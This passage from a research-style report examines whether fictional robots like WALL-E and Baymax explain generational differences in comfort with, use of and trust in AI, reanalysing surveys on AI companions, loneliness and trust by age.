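The West Virginia survey repeated part of Sundar and colleagues' design with adults of all ages and found no link between the number of characters people recalled and their reactions to a real robot. This apparent failure to replicate is weak evidence, because the published statistics imply that the test included only 49 of the 410 participants. These 49 had recalled between four and nine characters, averaging 6.6, whereas the averages for the separate categories suggest that a typical participant recalled three or four. The test therefore seems to have left out nearly everyone who recalled a typical number. Even a simple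 test on 49 people would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as Riek's.

### Fear of an uprising and personal unease

Other surveys suggest the opposite. In an American survey of 1,541 people, published in 2017, about 26% had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, and exposure to science fiction predicted greater fear. Science fiction seems unlikely to make people both more relaxed about robots and more afraid of them, so the surveys may have measured different things.

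Horstmann and Krämer's results suggest that people who knew more hostile robot characters expected more of a threat from robots. The researchers asked one set of questions about common science fiction scenarios, such as whether robots will try to free themselves from humans, and another about general anxiety, including whether humanoid robots scared people for no reason they could name. The table shows how the answers varied with the number of characters people knew, after controlling for their contact with real robots, the reports they had watched about robots, and their liking for and confidence with technology. The figures are standardised, so 0.28 means that people one standard deviation higher in knowledge of hostile robots were, on average, 0.28 standard deviations higher in expecting a threat.

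| | Expecting robots to become a threat | General anxiety about humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more hostile robots | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Knowing more friendly robots | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |

People who knew of a larger number of hostile fictional robots were more likely to expect an uprising, but they were not detectably more uneasy about having robots around. A person could believe that machines may someday take over and still be comfortable chatting with one. The popular claim is about comfort, so the right-hand column is more relevant to it, and neither number in that column is distinguishable from zero.

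In the left-hand column, each additional hostile character a participant knew was associated with a score 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale. Someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who knew none. But participants answered the questions about an uprising just after spending several minutes recalling and rating robot villains, and Horstmann and Krämer acknowledge that this order may have affected the answers.

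They also found that people with more experience of robots, including fictional ones, tended to think real robots were more capable. Those who thought so were more likely to expect robots in their own lives. Thinking robots are capable is different from liking them, so someone who has watched Data play the violin may overestimate real machines without liking them any better.

In the survey, 43% of participants thought robots would never be more intelligent than people, though such expectations were mostly guesswork at the time.

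### Sympathy for the characters

The feelings that robots arouse may matter more than the number of robots. In the West Virginia survey, participants watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray, who describes what he can do and asks viewers whether they think he is real. They then judged his mind and morals, and said how much they trusted him and whether they would accept an invitation to work with him on a project.

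People who felt more sympathy for the fictional robots they had named tended to trust Ray more, credit him with more feelings, and accept the invitation. Sundar and colleagues had found something similar among older adults, whose attitudes toward robots were more positive if the robots they recalled aroused sympathy or looked human. Viewers may therefore judge robots in general by how they feel about WALL-E, even if they have never thought about how robots work.

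The results gave less support to the mental-model explanation. Participants described in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They mostly wrote about tasks, programming and how robots compare with humans, and typically gave factory machines and vacuum cleaners as examples. There was no detectable difference in which themes they mentioned based on how many robot characters they recalled or how they rated them.

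Sympathy was only weakly linked to reactions to Ray. The analysis combined the two character ratings into one score and the eight reactions to Ray into another, weighted so that the two scores would correlate as strongly as possible. The scores shared about 7% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26.

Even this is probably a little high, because weights chosen to fit one sample also fit its chance patterns. With about 400 people and eight reactions, a single character rating would share around 2% of its variance with the best-fitting combination by chance alone. The correlations for single reactions also work out lower, at about 0.19 for trust in Ray's sincerity and about 0.15 for accepting his invitation.

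If the link is entirely causal, so that sympathy for fictional robots produces comfort with real ones, the size of the generation gap it could explain depends on how much more sympathy young people feel than older people. Nobody has measured that difference, so the table uses three invented values. It assumes a 100-point comfort scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example of a better experiment.

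| Extra sympathy among the young (standard deviations) | Resulting gap in comfort (points) | Chance that a random younger person is more comfortable than a random older one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 × 0.2 × 25 = 1.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 × 0.5 × 25 = 3.3 | 54% |
| 1.0 | 0.26 × 1.0 × 25 = 6.5 | 57% |

In the middle row, the difference in feeling is already substantial, since the average young person has more sympathy for robot characters than 69% of older people do. Yet it produces a gap of only about three points, roughly a fifth of the 15-point gap imagined earlier. One could hardly tell the two generations apart by their answers alone. Even a difference of a full standard deviation, which seems unlikely given how fondly older people remember *Star Wars* and *Lost in Space*, would explain less than half of the 15-point gap.

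### Do people like robots because they watched the films?

All of these calculations assume that people encountered the stories before they came to like robots. Riek and colleagues concede that fans of science fiction may have been interested in technology to begin with, and their sample probably included many such fans. Nearly half of the participants were at a Secret Cinema event in London, where people buy tickets for an unnamed film and come in costume. The film was *Blade Runner*, and the survey took place outside a room with a robot in it.

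Horstmann and Krämer's data can partly test this because they also measured how much people liked technology. Before they controlled for this, people who knew of more friendly robots tended to be less anxious (a coefficient of −0.16). Afterwards, the link was about a third weaker (−0.11) and no longer significant. Liking technology predicted low anxiety much better (−0.32). Adding it and people's confidence in using technology raised the share of variation in anxiety explained from 5% to 17%.

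Adjusting for people's keenness on gadgets could remove part of a film's real effect, if seeing that film in childhood is what made them keen. The adjustment could also be too small, since a questionnaire about electronic devices won't capture every reason a person enjoys robot films.

The link between hostile robots in fiction and expecting a threat barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28, after accounting for a general liking for technology, so that liking does not explain the link. But people who already worry about machines may seek out films about hostile ones, which would produce the same figure.

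Sympathy for fictional robots and trust in real ones may also be linked without either causing the other. People who feel sorry for a dented car or apologise to a chair will probably both pity WALL-E and warm to Ray. Some people also tend to give high ratings to everything. It would help to ask the same participants how much sympathy they feel for human characters or animals. If sympathy for Bambi predicted trust in Ray just as well, the link would have little to do with robots on screen.

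To see which came first, watching science fiction or supporting AI, Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their participants again about six months later. Those who had been watching more science fiction at the start had not become detectably more supportive of AI. People who watched it nearly every day moved about 0.06 points further in favour, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely watched it, with a margin of error from roughly −0.1 to +0.2. Following technology news made more difference, at about 0.3 points between the same extremes.

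Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with technology news and conversation. Frequent viewers became more supportive if they also followed technology news. Among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, those who watched more science fiction became less supportive. The researchers had not predicted a direction for that second result, so another survey would need to replicate it before anyone relies much on it.

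Six months in adulthood is a poor test of the effects of childhood viewing, and decades of viewing could already have shaped most participants' attitudes by 2020. But the result counts against the simplest form of cultivation theory, in which attitudes keep moving towards what people see on screen.

A later survey did find a connection with science fiction, but it asked about technologies that don't exist. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, which means altering other planets so people can live on them. Viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both. Participants who said they became more absorbed in the genre were more supportive of terraforming, but not of mind uploading. However, people who rarely watched science fiction automatically received the lowest absorption score, so that score partly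 reflects how often people watched it.

The researchers questioned everyone only once, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies. A general enthusiasm for the future could lead people both to the films and to their views on terraforming, even if it may seem odd for anyone to choose films because of those views.

### The missing comparison by generation

None of these surveys reports whether young people's comfort with AI comes from the robots they saw on screen. Sundar and colleagues studied only older adults. Riek and colleagues studied people aged 19 to 73, but most were close in age, and the researchers did not split the results by age. Horstmann and Krämer recorded participants' ages, as did the West Virginia researcher, but none of them published results by age group.

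Two of the surveys included age in their analyses. In the 2024 survey, younger people were more supportive of mind uploading and terraforming. Neither technology is represented by a fictional character like Baymax, so this looks more like a general openness to new things than affection for a particular kind of character. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, age made almost no difference to support for AI once the researchers controlled for education, reliance on technology, news habits and other factors. Young and old people may still have held different views, since some of those factors may be why the young differ, but little of the difference is left for childhood films to explain.

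Horstmann and Krämer and the West Virginia researcher have all made their data public, so a direct test would be fairly easy. An analyst could measure the gap in attitudes between younger and older participants, then measure it again among people who know the same number of friendly characters or feel the same sympathy for them. If friendly robots explain the gap, it should be considerably smaller the second time. That wouldn't prove that the films caused the gap, but an unchanged gap would rule them out as a major cause in those samples.

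Both datasets predate ChatGPT and mostly concern robots with bodies. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of their students in 2021–22 and the other half in 2024–25. Many of those interviewed earlier had no experience of AI beyond assistants such as Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about it. Many of those interviewed later had used ChatGPT or similar programs and relied more on that experience. Some thought that using AI had shown how exaggerated the films were, while others found the films more believable than before.

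## Who uses and accepts AI companions, by age

The popular claim assumes that young people are more at ease with AI than older people are. Surveys of who uses AI companions can only partly test this, because people who use a companion have accepted it but may still feel uneasy about it, and people who have never used one may just not need one.

The newest large survey comes from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. Far more had used it to look up information (82%) or ask for advice (68%). Two-thirds had not used an AI companion, although nearly all of them were small children or at primary school when *Big Hero 6* came out and should be among the keenest users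 if the popular claim is right.

AI had not replaced friends for most companion users. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI companions, 26% of the sample would have both a companion and a strong friendship, which is 79% of the 33% who used companions. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. The researchers advise caution in comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, since people may expect different things from each.

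The survey included nobody over 22, so it can't show whether young people differ from their parents.

### How the definition changes the figure

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI companions range from about one in ten to nearly three in four, mostly because the survey questions differed. The highest figure, 72%, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, and counts anyone who had used a companion at least once. Teenagers were told that companions could include ChatGPT or Claude, and the examples of use ranged from chatting about their day to role-playing with a character from a favourite show. One short conversation on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, was enough to count. Asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and 33% chose at least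 one social use.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (*How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026) found that 16% of 1,458 teenagers surveyed by Pew had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a Digital Wellness Lab survey of about 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. About 31% of the Americans said they often or almost always used chatbots to socialise, including for companionship. This is nearly twice Pew's figure for casual conversation, even though Pew counted anyone who had ever done it.

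Part of the difference arises because Bickham and colleagues surveyed only teenagers who had used a chatbot. In Pew's survey, 64% had. If 31% of those socialised with chatbots often, that would be about 20% of all teenagers, which is still above 16%. The rest could come from the wording or from how each survey found its participants. Pew reached teenagers through their parents, who belonged to a randomly recruited panel and answered part of the survey themselves. Teenagers may be less candid when a parent has just answered questions in the same survey.

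The JED Foundation, a mental health group, used the broadest category in its survey of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would fit JED's category, but few people would say he has an AI companion.

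| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Uses one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| | | Uses one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for fun | 47% |
| | | Ever used one for casual conversation | 16% |
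| | | Ever used one for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Digital Wellness Lab, late 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 who had used a chatbot | Often uses one to socialise | 31% |
| JED Foundation, 2026 | American schoolchildren aged 9–17 | Schoolwork, plus companionship or stress | Nearly two-thirds |

Several reports give a figure of about a third of young people, but the match is partly a coincidence. Gallup's survey found 33%. Common Sense Media also found 33% for social uses, a figure that includes teenagers who only practised making conversation. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a share of just over a third in research across 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation.

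Most companion users in Young Life's study said they had friends or relatives who were harder to confide in than their AI. This is not very surprising, because most people have a relative they would rather not confide in. Christian Today's *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds* presents the same research as being about friendship, which is a stronger claim than saying that young people have AI companions.

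### AI compared with friends

Robb and Mann also asked teenagers how satisfying they found conversations with AI companions compared to conversations with real-life friends. Ten percent found the AI conversations more satisfying, 21% about the same, and 67% less satisfying. Most of that last group found them much less satisfying.

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the survey, adds the first two figures together to report that about one in three teenagers find AI conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. This is correct but easy to misread. The web address of a Fox News story states that a third of teenagers prefer AI, when the figure is 10%. The story also says the survey revealed that AI use is most widespread among people aged 13 to 17, which the survey could not have shown because it included only that age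 group.

The published figures may understate how satisfied users are. Robb and Mann report them as shares of all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion and so had nothing to compare. If all the non-users answered "less satisfying", then 43% of users (31 ÷ 72) found AI at least as satisfying as their friends, and 14% found it more satisfying.

Users' behavior suggests that most still put their friends first. About 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. A third of users had at some point discussed something important with an AI instead of a person, but only 4% did so frequently.

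### Use among adults

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) allows a comparison between generations because it reports how American adults of different ages who use the internet answered the same questions. The table shows these results alongside each group's age when *WALL-E* came out and its general use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, taken from an earlier survey by the center (2025).

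| Age in May 2026 | Age when *WALL-E* came out | AI companion users, May 2026 | Ever use chatbots, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12 or younger | 36% | 77% |
| 30–49 | 12–32 | 38% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 32–47 | 17% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 47 or older | 14% | 28% |

People in their thirties and forties were about as likely to use AI companions as people under 30, with a two-point difference that is well within sampling error. Most of the older group were adults or nearly so when *WALL-E* came out, and all of them were at least 18 when Baymax appeared. If films seen in childhood explained the age difference in companion use, use should drop at around age 30, but it drops at around 50.

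Rainie and Husser (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Companions* that about 62% of the 1,000 companion users were 35 or older, so the typical adult user was at least 17 when *WALL-E* was released.

Much of the drop after 50 seems to be because fewer people over 50 use chatbots at all. Dividing the third column of the table by the fourth gives a rough estimate of the share of chatbot users in each age group who use them as companions: 47%, 62%, 40% and 50%, from youngest to oldest. By this estimate, chatbot users over 65 are about as likely as those under 30 to use one for social or personal purposes.

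These percentages are too high because more people have started using chatbots since January 2025. If older people caught up during that time, the true figures for them would have fallen the most. Also, the first survey covered all adults, while the second covered only those online.

Friendly robots in fiction may have made young people more willing to try chatbots, but there are more ordinary reasons to try one, such as having a job. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week, compared with 49% of those who were not working.

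Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) counts adults as companion users if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. It describes all 27% of adults who qualified as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, although this definition would include someone who had only asked ChatGPT for limericks for amusement.

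Two-thirds of the companion users had used AI for entertainment, and 38%, or about 10% of adults online, had asked it for advice on personal matters. Those who asked for advice would still count if entertainment were excluded, so the total would be between 10% and 27% of adults online. The survey's published age figures use only the broad definition, which includes entertainment, so young adults could still stand out on the more personal uses.

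### Teenagers and adults on the same uses

The surveys of teenagers and adults asked about some of the same personal uses. The adult figures are percentages of companion users, who make up 27% of adults online, so multiplying them by 0.27 gives percentages of all adults online.

| Use of AI | Teenagers, 2025 | Adults online, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As a friend | 9% | 0.27 × 31% = 8% |
| For emotional support, or to discuss feelings | 12% | 0.27 × 32% = 9% |
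| For role-play | 12% | 0.27 × 17% = 5% |
| For romance | 8% | 0.27 × 9% = 2% |

Teenagers were hardly more likely than adults to have an AI friend, but they were clearly more likely to use AI for role-play and romance. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) found that one in ten young people in Britain reported intimate or sexual interactions with AI companions.

This pattern fits poorly with the popular claim that children's films shaped how young people use AI. The robots in those films are mostly friends and helpers, like Baymax, so if the claim were true, young people should differ most from older people in using AI for friendship. An age effect fits better, because teenagers experiment with romance and identity in any decade.

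The comparison is rough, however. The teenagers chose from a list of uses, whereas the adults were asked directly whether their AI was a friend, which may have led more of them to say yes. The surveys were also a year apart, and use was growing. But the adult figures include many people over 50, who seldom use companions. If companion users of all ages are equally likely to consider an AI a friend, about 11% of adults under 50 do, slightly more than the figure for teenagers.

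Teenagers seem keener than adults on chatbots as entertainment. Pew found that 47% of teenagers had used them for fun, compared with about 18% of online adults in the Elon survey. Pew counted any past use and Elon counted only the last six months, but that probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

Use also rises quickly during childhood. NPR reports that in a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, and by age 13 nearly three-quarters had used chatbots. This rise probably has more to do with homework, having their own phones, and the minimum age of 13 on most popular chatbots than with films, since 10-year-olds and 13-year-olds have grown up with much the same ones.

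### Fictional characters as companions

Some people's AI companion is a chatbot that plays a character from a film, game or book. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of teenagers used AI companions for role-play or imaginative scenarios. At the time, Character.AI marketed its service to children as young as 13.

Role-play means something different in other surveys. Bickham and colleagues found that 31% of American teenagers who had used chatbots frequently used them for role-play, but their examples were simulating conversations and practising speaking. The Elon survey asked adults about role-playing scenarios they might face. Someone rehearsing a job interview would count in both surveys, even with no fictional character involved. A better clue is that 8% of the adult companion users, or about 2% of adults online, had used Character.AI in the past six months, though some of them may have talked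 only to characters they made up.

None of these surveys reports which characters people choose. A girl who loves a fantasy novel might start talking to its hero on Character.AI without ever having cared about robots. Fiction would have led her to an AI companion, but friendly robots on screen would have played no part. If most role-play is like this, it supports the claim that people come to AI for the characters they already love, which is different from the popular claim.

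Role-play could also strengthen the mental-model explanation, which predicts little effect on comfort with ordinary chatbots because they are so unlike Baymax. A chatbot that uses Baymax's name and way of speaking is much more like him, so fondness for the film could carry over directly. The same is true of HAL, though, who is easier to imitate because he is mostly a voice. These surveys don't test whether enjoying such a conversation makes anyone more comfortable with AI in general.

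### Loneliness and other differences among the young

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. The researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship affects users' social lives, or something else explains both. Young people with friends they knew only online were also more likely to use AI for companionship. It is also unclear whether AI adds to their human relationships or replaces them.

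A JED Foundation survey found a similar link with mental health. Schoolchildren who used AI when in distress reported worse well-being and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show which came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who did not work on the survey, said early findings by other researchers suggest the effect may run in both directions.

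Among American teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, 57% of daily users agreed that their chatbot made them feel less lonely, compared with 27% of less frequent users. This is compatible with Gallup's result, because users could be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots help them. But lonely teenagers may misjudge the effect, and a survey taken at one time can't show how they would have felt without the chatbot.

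Loneliness is probably a minor reason for most use of AI companions. When Robb and Mann asked teenage users why they used them, the most common answers were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Fewer than one in ten said the companions helped them feel less lonely. Among the adult companion users in the Elon survey, 20% had used AI when lonely, or about 5% of all adults online.

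Loneliness also does not explain the age pattern very well. People aged 19 to 29 were the loneliest in the Meta-Gallup survey, but Americans aged 30 to 49 use companions as much as younger adults do. Loneliness may still explain who forms the closest attachments, but a definition of companion use that includes amusement would obscure that link.

People of the same age also differ in how they use and view chatbots, in ways that films are unlikely to explain. Pew found that 21% of Black teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 8% of white teenagers. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, 39% of American boys frequently socialised with chatbots, compared with 24% of girls, and boys were more likely to agree that a chatbot can serve as a friend (46% and 33%). WALL-E was much more popular with women than with men in the 2017 poll of favourite robots, so affection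 for him does not seem to predict who will befriend a chatbot.

The difference between boys and girls is uncertain. In Robb and Mann's survey, girls were slightly more likely than boys to have tried an AI companion (75% and 69%). Both results could be right if more girls try companions but more boys use chatbots heavily. Robb and Mann's question was also much broader.

### Approval and misgivings

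Acceptance includes approving of other people's use, which surveys measure less often. Pew asked the parents of the teenagers it surveyed which uses of chatbots they would be comfortable with. 28% were OK with their child having casual conversations with one, and 18% with their child getting emotional support or advice. Emotional support was the only use on the list that most parents (58%) opposed.

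Older parents were less willing to let their teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, which 13% of them would allow, compared with 20% of parents under 50. For casual conversation, the share was 28% in both age groups, but fathers were more willing to allow it than mothers (33% and 24%). These figures are limited evidence of whether people become less accepting of AI companions with age. They tell us little about the youngest adults, who don't yet have teenage children, and parents may object to a chatbot befriending their own 13-year-old but not to one befriending another adult.

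Many young people who use chatbots have misgivings about them. Everyone in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey had used one, but only 38% of the Americans agreed that a chatbot can serve as a friend, and 29% said chatbots were creepy or freaked them out. About 43% thought AI had a positive effect on young people, and 35% thought the effect was negative. In Robb and Mann's survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

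Adults have similar reservations. More than half of the companion users in the Elon survey expected AI to increase isolation and loneliness, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. 59% preferred talking to friends or family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Among adults in general, Rainie and Anderson found that 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people.

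So young people's high rate of use doesn't show that they approve of AI companions. But the questions about misgivings mostly concern AI's effects or the respondent's own experience. Someone who worries that AI will make society lonelier might still see nothing wrong with a friend who talks to a chatbot every night. To measure approval directly, researchers would have to describe such a friend to people of every age and ask what they think.

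### What repeated surveys could reveal

Surveys that have repeated a question mainly show rapid change among everyone. Rainie and Anderson report that chatbot use among American adults rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. Use grew in every demographic group, which makes this a period effect. The real increase was probably larger, because the earlier survey counted people who had ever used chatbots and the later one counted only those who had used them in the past week.

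Teenagers' unease may be fading too, according to Bickham and colleagues. They compare the 29% of American teenagers who called chatbots creepy in late 2025 with 35% in the lab's 2024 survey and 44% in a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute. The figures rose before they fell, so differences between the surveys probably explain some of the change. The latest survey left out teenagers who had never used a chatbot, who may find chatbots creepiest. If the decline is real, young people may be getting used to AI without liking it more, since Generation Z's excitement about AI was falling at the same time.

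None of this evidence separates the effects of age from those of birth cohort. If Gallup repeated its survey in 2036, it could compare 15- to 22-year-olds then and now, which would remove differences due to age. But the two groups would differ both in birth year and in the AI available to them, which will presumably have changed a great deal.

Repeating the Elon survey would be more useful because it includes all adults. Repeated surveys can't separate steady trends, but they can track a departure from a straight line, such as the survey's steep drop after age 49. If Elon asked the same questions in 2036, a drop caused by people's stage of life should still be at around 50, while one caused by when they were born should have moved to around 60. If older people are just slower to take up chatbots, the drop should have shrunk or disappeared. The survey would need narrower age groups, since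 the current ones are too wide to distinguish a sudden drop at 50 from a steep slope between 40 and 60.

Even if the drop in use moved to age 60, it would not support the popular claim. The group with higher use would be everyone born since about 1976, and its oldest members were already in their thirties when *WALL-E* came out.

If childhood films have an effect, people now in their twenties should differ from people in their late thirties and forties. The Elon survey shows no such difference, although another cause could be hiding it. Chatbot use has grown sharply among workers and parents of children under 18, many of whom are between 30 and 49. If jobs and children have increased companion use in that group, people now in their twenties might use companions more than that group does now when they reach the same age. A survey could check this today by comparing people in their twenties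 and forties who have similar jobs and family lives.

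## Trust in AI and robots among children, teenagers and adults

The 2023 survey that Freire-Sánchez and colleagues took as their starting point was about trust in AI, not comfort with it. Nicole Gillespie and her colleagues had questioned adults in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The survey is now useful mainly as a baseline because hardly anyone who answered had talked to a modern chatbot.

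The team's next survey, described in *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Younger adults trusted AI more, but most of the difference was between middle-aged and older people.

| Age | Age when *WALL-E* came out | Willing to trust AI | Highly accept AI | Use AI at least every few months | Have had AI training |
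|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 18 or younger | 51% | 42% | 84% | 56% |
| 35–54 | 18–38 | 48% | 35% | 69% | 41% |
| 55 and over | 38 or older | 38% | 24% | 44% | 20% |

The youngest and middle groups differ in trust by only three points. Nobody in the middle group was a young child when *WALL-E* came out, and its oldest members were about 14 when *The Terminator* came out. If childhood films explained who trusts AI, the gap between these two groups should be much wider. In the Elon survey, people in their twenties and forties also used AI companions at similar rates, while older people used them less.

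Age also makes more difference to use of AI than to trust in it. Regular use is 40 percentage points higher in the youngest group than in the oldest, high acceptance is 18 points higher and willingness to trust is 13 points higher. Income makes far more difference to trust than age does, with 69% of people with high incomes willing to trust AI, compared with 32% of those with low incomes.

Training could account for much of the age gap. Of people with some education or training in AI, 60% were willing to trust it, compared with 37% of everyone else. If training causes this 23-point difference and has the same effect at every age, the youngest group's extra training would explain about 8 points (0.36 × 23) of its 13-point gap with the oldest group. It would also explain the whole 3-point gap with the middle group (0.15 × 23). This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of training, because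 people who already trust AI are more likely to take a course on it.

The age figures also combine data from all 47 countries. People in emerging economies are more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones (57% and 39%), and emerging economies tend to have younger populations. Differences between countries may therefore explain part of the apparent age gap.

### What the adults were trusting

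Gillespie's team defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or giving it personal information, because one expects it to work well. They separately asked whether AI deserves trust. About 65% of people thought AI systems could provide accurate and reliable output, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. The 65% figure is close to a measure of trust in AI's reliability, but the 52% figure is only loosely related to trust in its sincerity, since a system could protect people's data and still flatter them.

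The researchers randomly assigned each person questions about one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI such as ChatGPT, AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, or AI that helps managers choose staff. People trusted medical AI the most. None of the four was an AI companion, so the survey can't show whether people of any age would believe a chatbot that said it cared about them.

People who trusted AI were much more likely to accept it (a correlation of 0.70) and somewhat more likely to use it (0.48). Trust accounts for about half of the variation in acceptance but less than a quarter of the variation in use (the squares of those correlations). So many people use AI without trusting it much, perhaps because their job requires it or because a wrong answer would do them little harm.

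Use of AI has risen over time while trust in it has fallen. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Childhood experiences are unlikely to explain changes over only two years. The nine-point fall in willingness to rely on AI is about three times as large as the gap in trust between the youngest and middle age groups.

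In the team's statistical model, the best predictor of trust was the belief that existing laws were adequate and that companies, governments and other institutions would use AI in the public interest. Its standardised effect was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI and 0.11 for knowledge and training. The model is based on correlations, and confidence in the organisations behind AI is similar to trust in AI itself. The model also did not measure what people had watched. But if trust works roughly this way, affection for Baymax may affect it less than people's opinion of the company that made the chatbot.

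### Teenagers' doubts

The global survey leaves out everyone under 18, including those who were small children when *Big Hero 6* came out. American teenagers use AI companions widely but don't especially trust them. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% had used a companion and half distrusted the information and advice that companions give, so at least 22% of all teenagers (72 + 50 − 100) did both.

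Among teenagers aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted information from an AI companion, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. The two groups were born within about five years of one another and grew up with much the same films, so age and experience are likelier causes of the difference than films. Older teenagers have had more time to notice a chatbot's mistakes, and their harder homework gives them more chances to do so.

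This is a steep decline for such a small difference in age. The two groups are about two and a half years apart on average and differ by seven points, while adults under 35 and those aged 35 to 54 are nearly two decades apart and differ by three. The surveys asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But trust clearly doesn't fall steadily from childhood to old age, which is the pattern one might expect if each generation were a little more trusting than the last.

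Bickham and colleagues got more favourable answers by asking teenagers about a particular chatbot they used at least once a week. More than two-thirds called it accurate, at least two-thirds called it warm, and 61% of the Americans called it unbiased. People don't usually keep using a chatbot they consider inaccurate, so regular users should rate their own chatbot well even if teenagers in general are sceptical.

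Among the same teenagers, about 44% of the Americans often or almost always compared a chatbot's information with other sources. Checking isn't a very good measure of distrust, because someone may not check an answer that doesn't matter to them. French teenagers used chatbots least and were less positive than the Americans about AI's effect on young people, but only 26% of them regularly checked the answers. A 17-year-old French boy said AI rarely disappoints him because he expects nothing from it.

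McClain and colleagues asked American teenagers whether today's AI would do various jobs better or worse than a person, a question that comes closer to measuring trust in its abilities. About half thought it would be worse at deciding whom to hire, and only 15% thought it would be better. More teenagers also expected AI to be worse than expected it to be better at driving, diagnosing illness and writing songs. Teaching a skill was the only task where the balance favoured AI, with about a third expecting it to do better and about a quarter expecting it to do worse. Adults in Pew's surveys have generally ranked AI below people too, so growing up with friendly robots does not seem to have made teenagers unusual on this measure.

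Google's research in Britain is less informative about AI than its headlines suggest. For *The Future Report* (2026), Google and the youth consultancy Livity surveyed more than 6,000 teenagers. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 77% said they always or often stopped to consider whether they could trust what they found online. That question covers everything online, including news sites and strangers' videos. It is also easy to say yes to, since few teenagers would want to admit that they believe whatever they read. Google sells AI products to families and schools, so it has an interest in presenting young users as careful.

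In the same survey, 18% of the teenagers chatted to AI "as a friend". Good intentions matter more than accuracy in a friend, but surveys of AI companions seldom ask about intentions. More than six in ten American teenagers did tell Common Sense Media that major technology companies could not be trusted to put their mental health, safety and well-being first. A teenager who distrusts these companies might still think that her own chatbot is on her side.

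Young people in Britain seem to have mixed feelings about emotional support from AI. Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) found that 41% thought AI could be a great source of emotional support, while 45% worried about people their age getting really close to AI, as if it were a friend. Some probably hold both opinions because they are confident about their own use but worried about their classmates'.

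### Whom small children believe

Three-year-olds can't fill in a questionnaire about trust, so psychologists watch whom they choose to learn from. Children learn most facts from other people, and, as OUPblog explains, even preschoolers keep track of who has been a good source. The selective trust task makes use of this. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version with two robots that differed only in colour:

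1. The child watches a video in which a woman asks the robots to name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets them all right and the other gets them all wrong.
2. The child then sees an object nobody would recognise, such as a blob of plastic, and says which robot they would ask for its name.
3. Each robot offers a different made-up name, perhaps "gobi" or "danu", and the child says which name is right.

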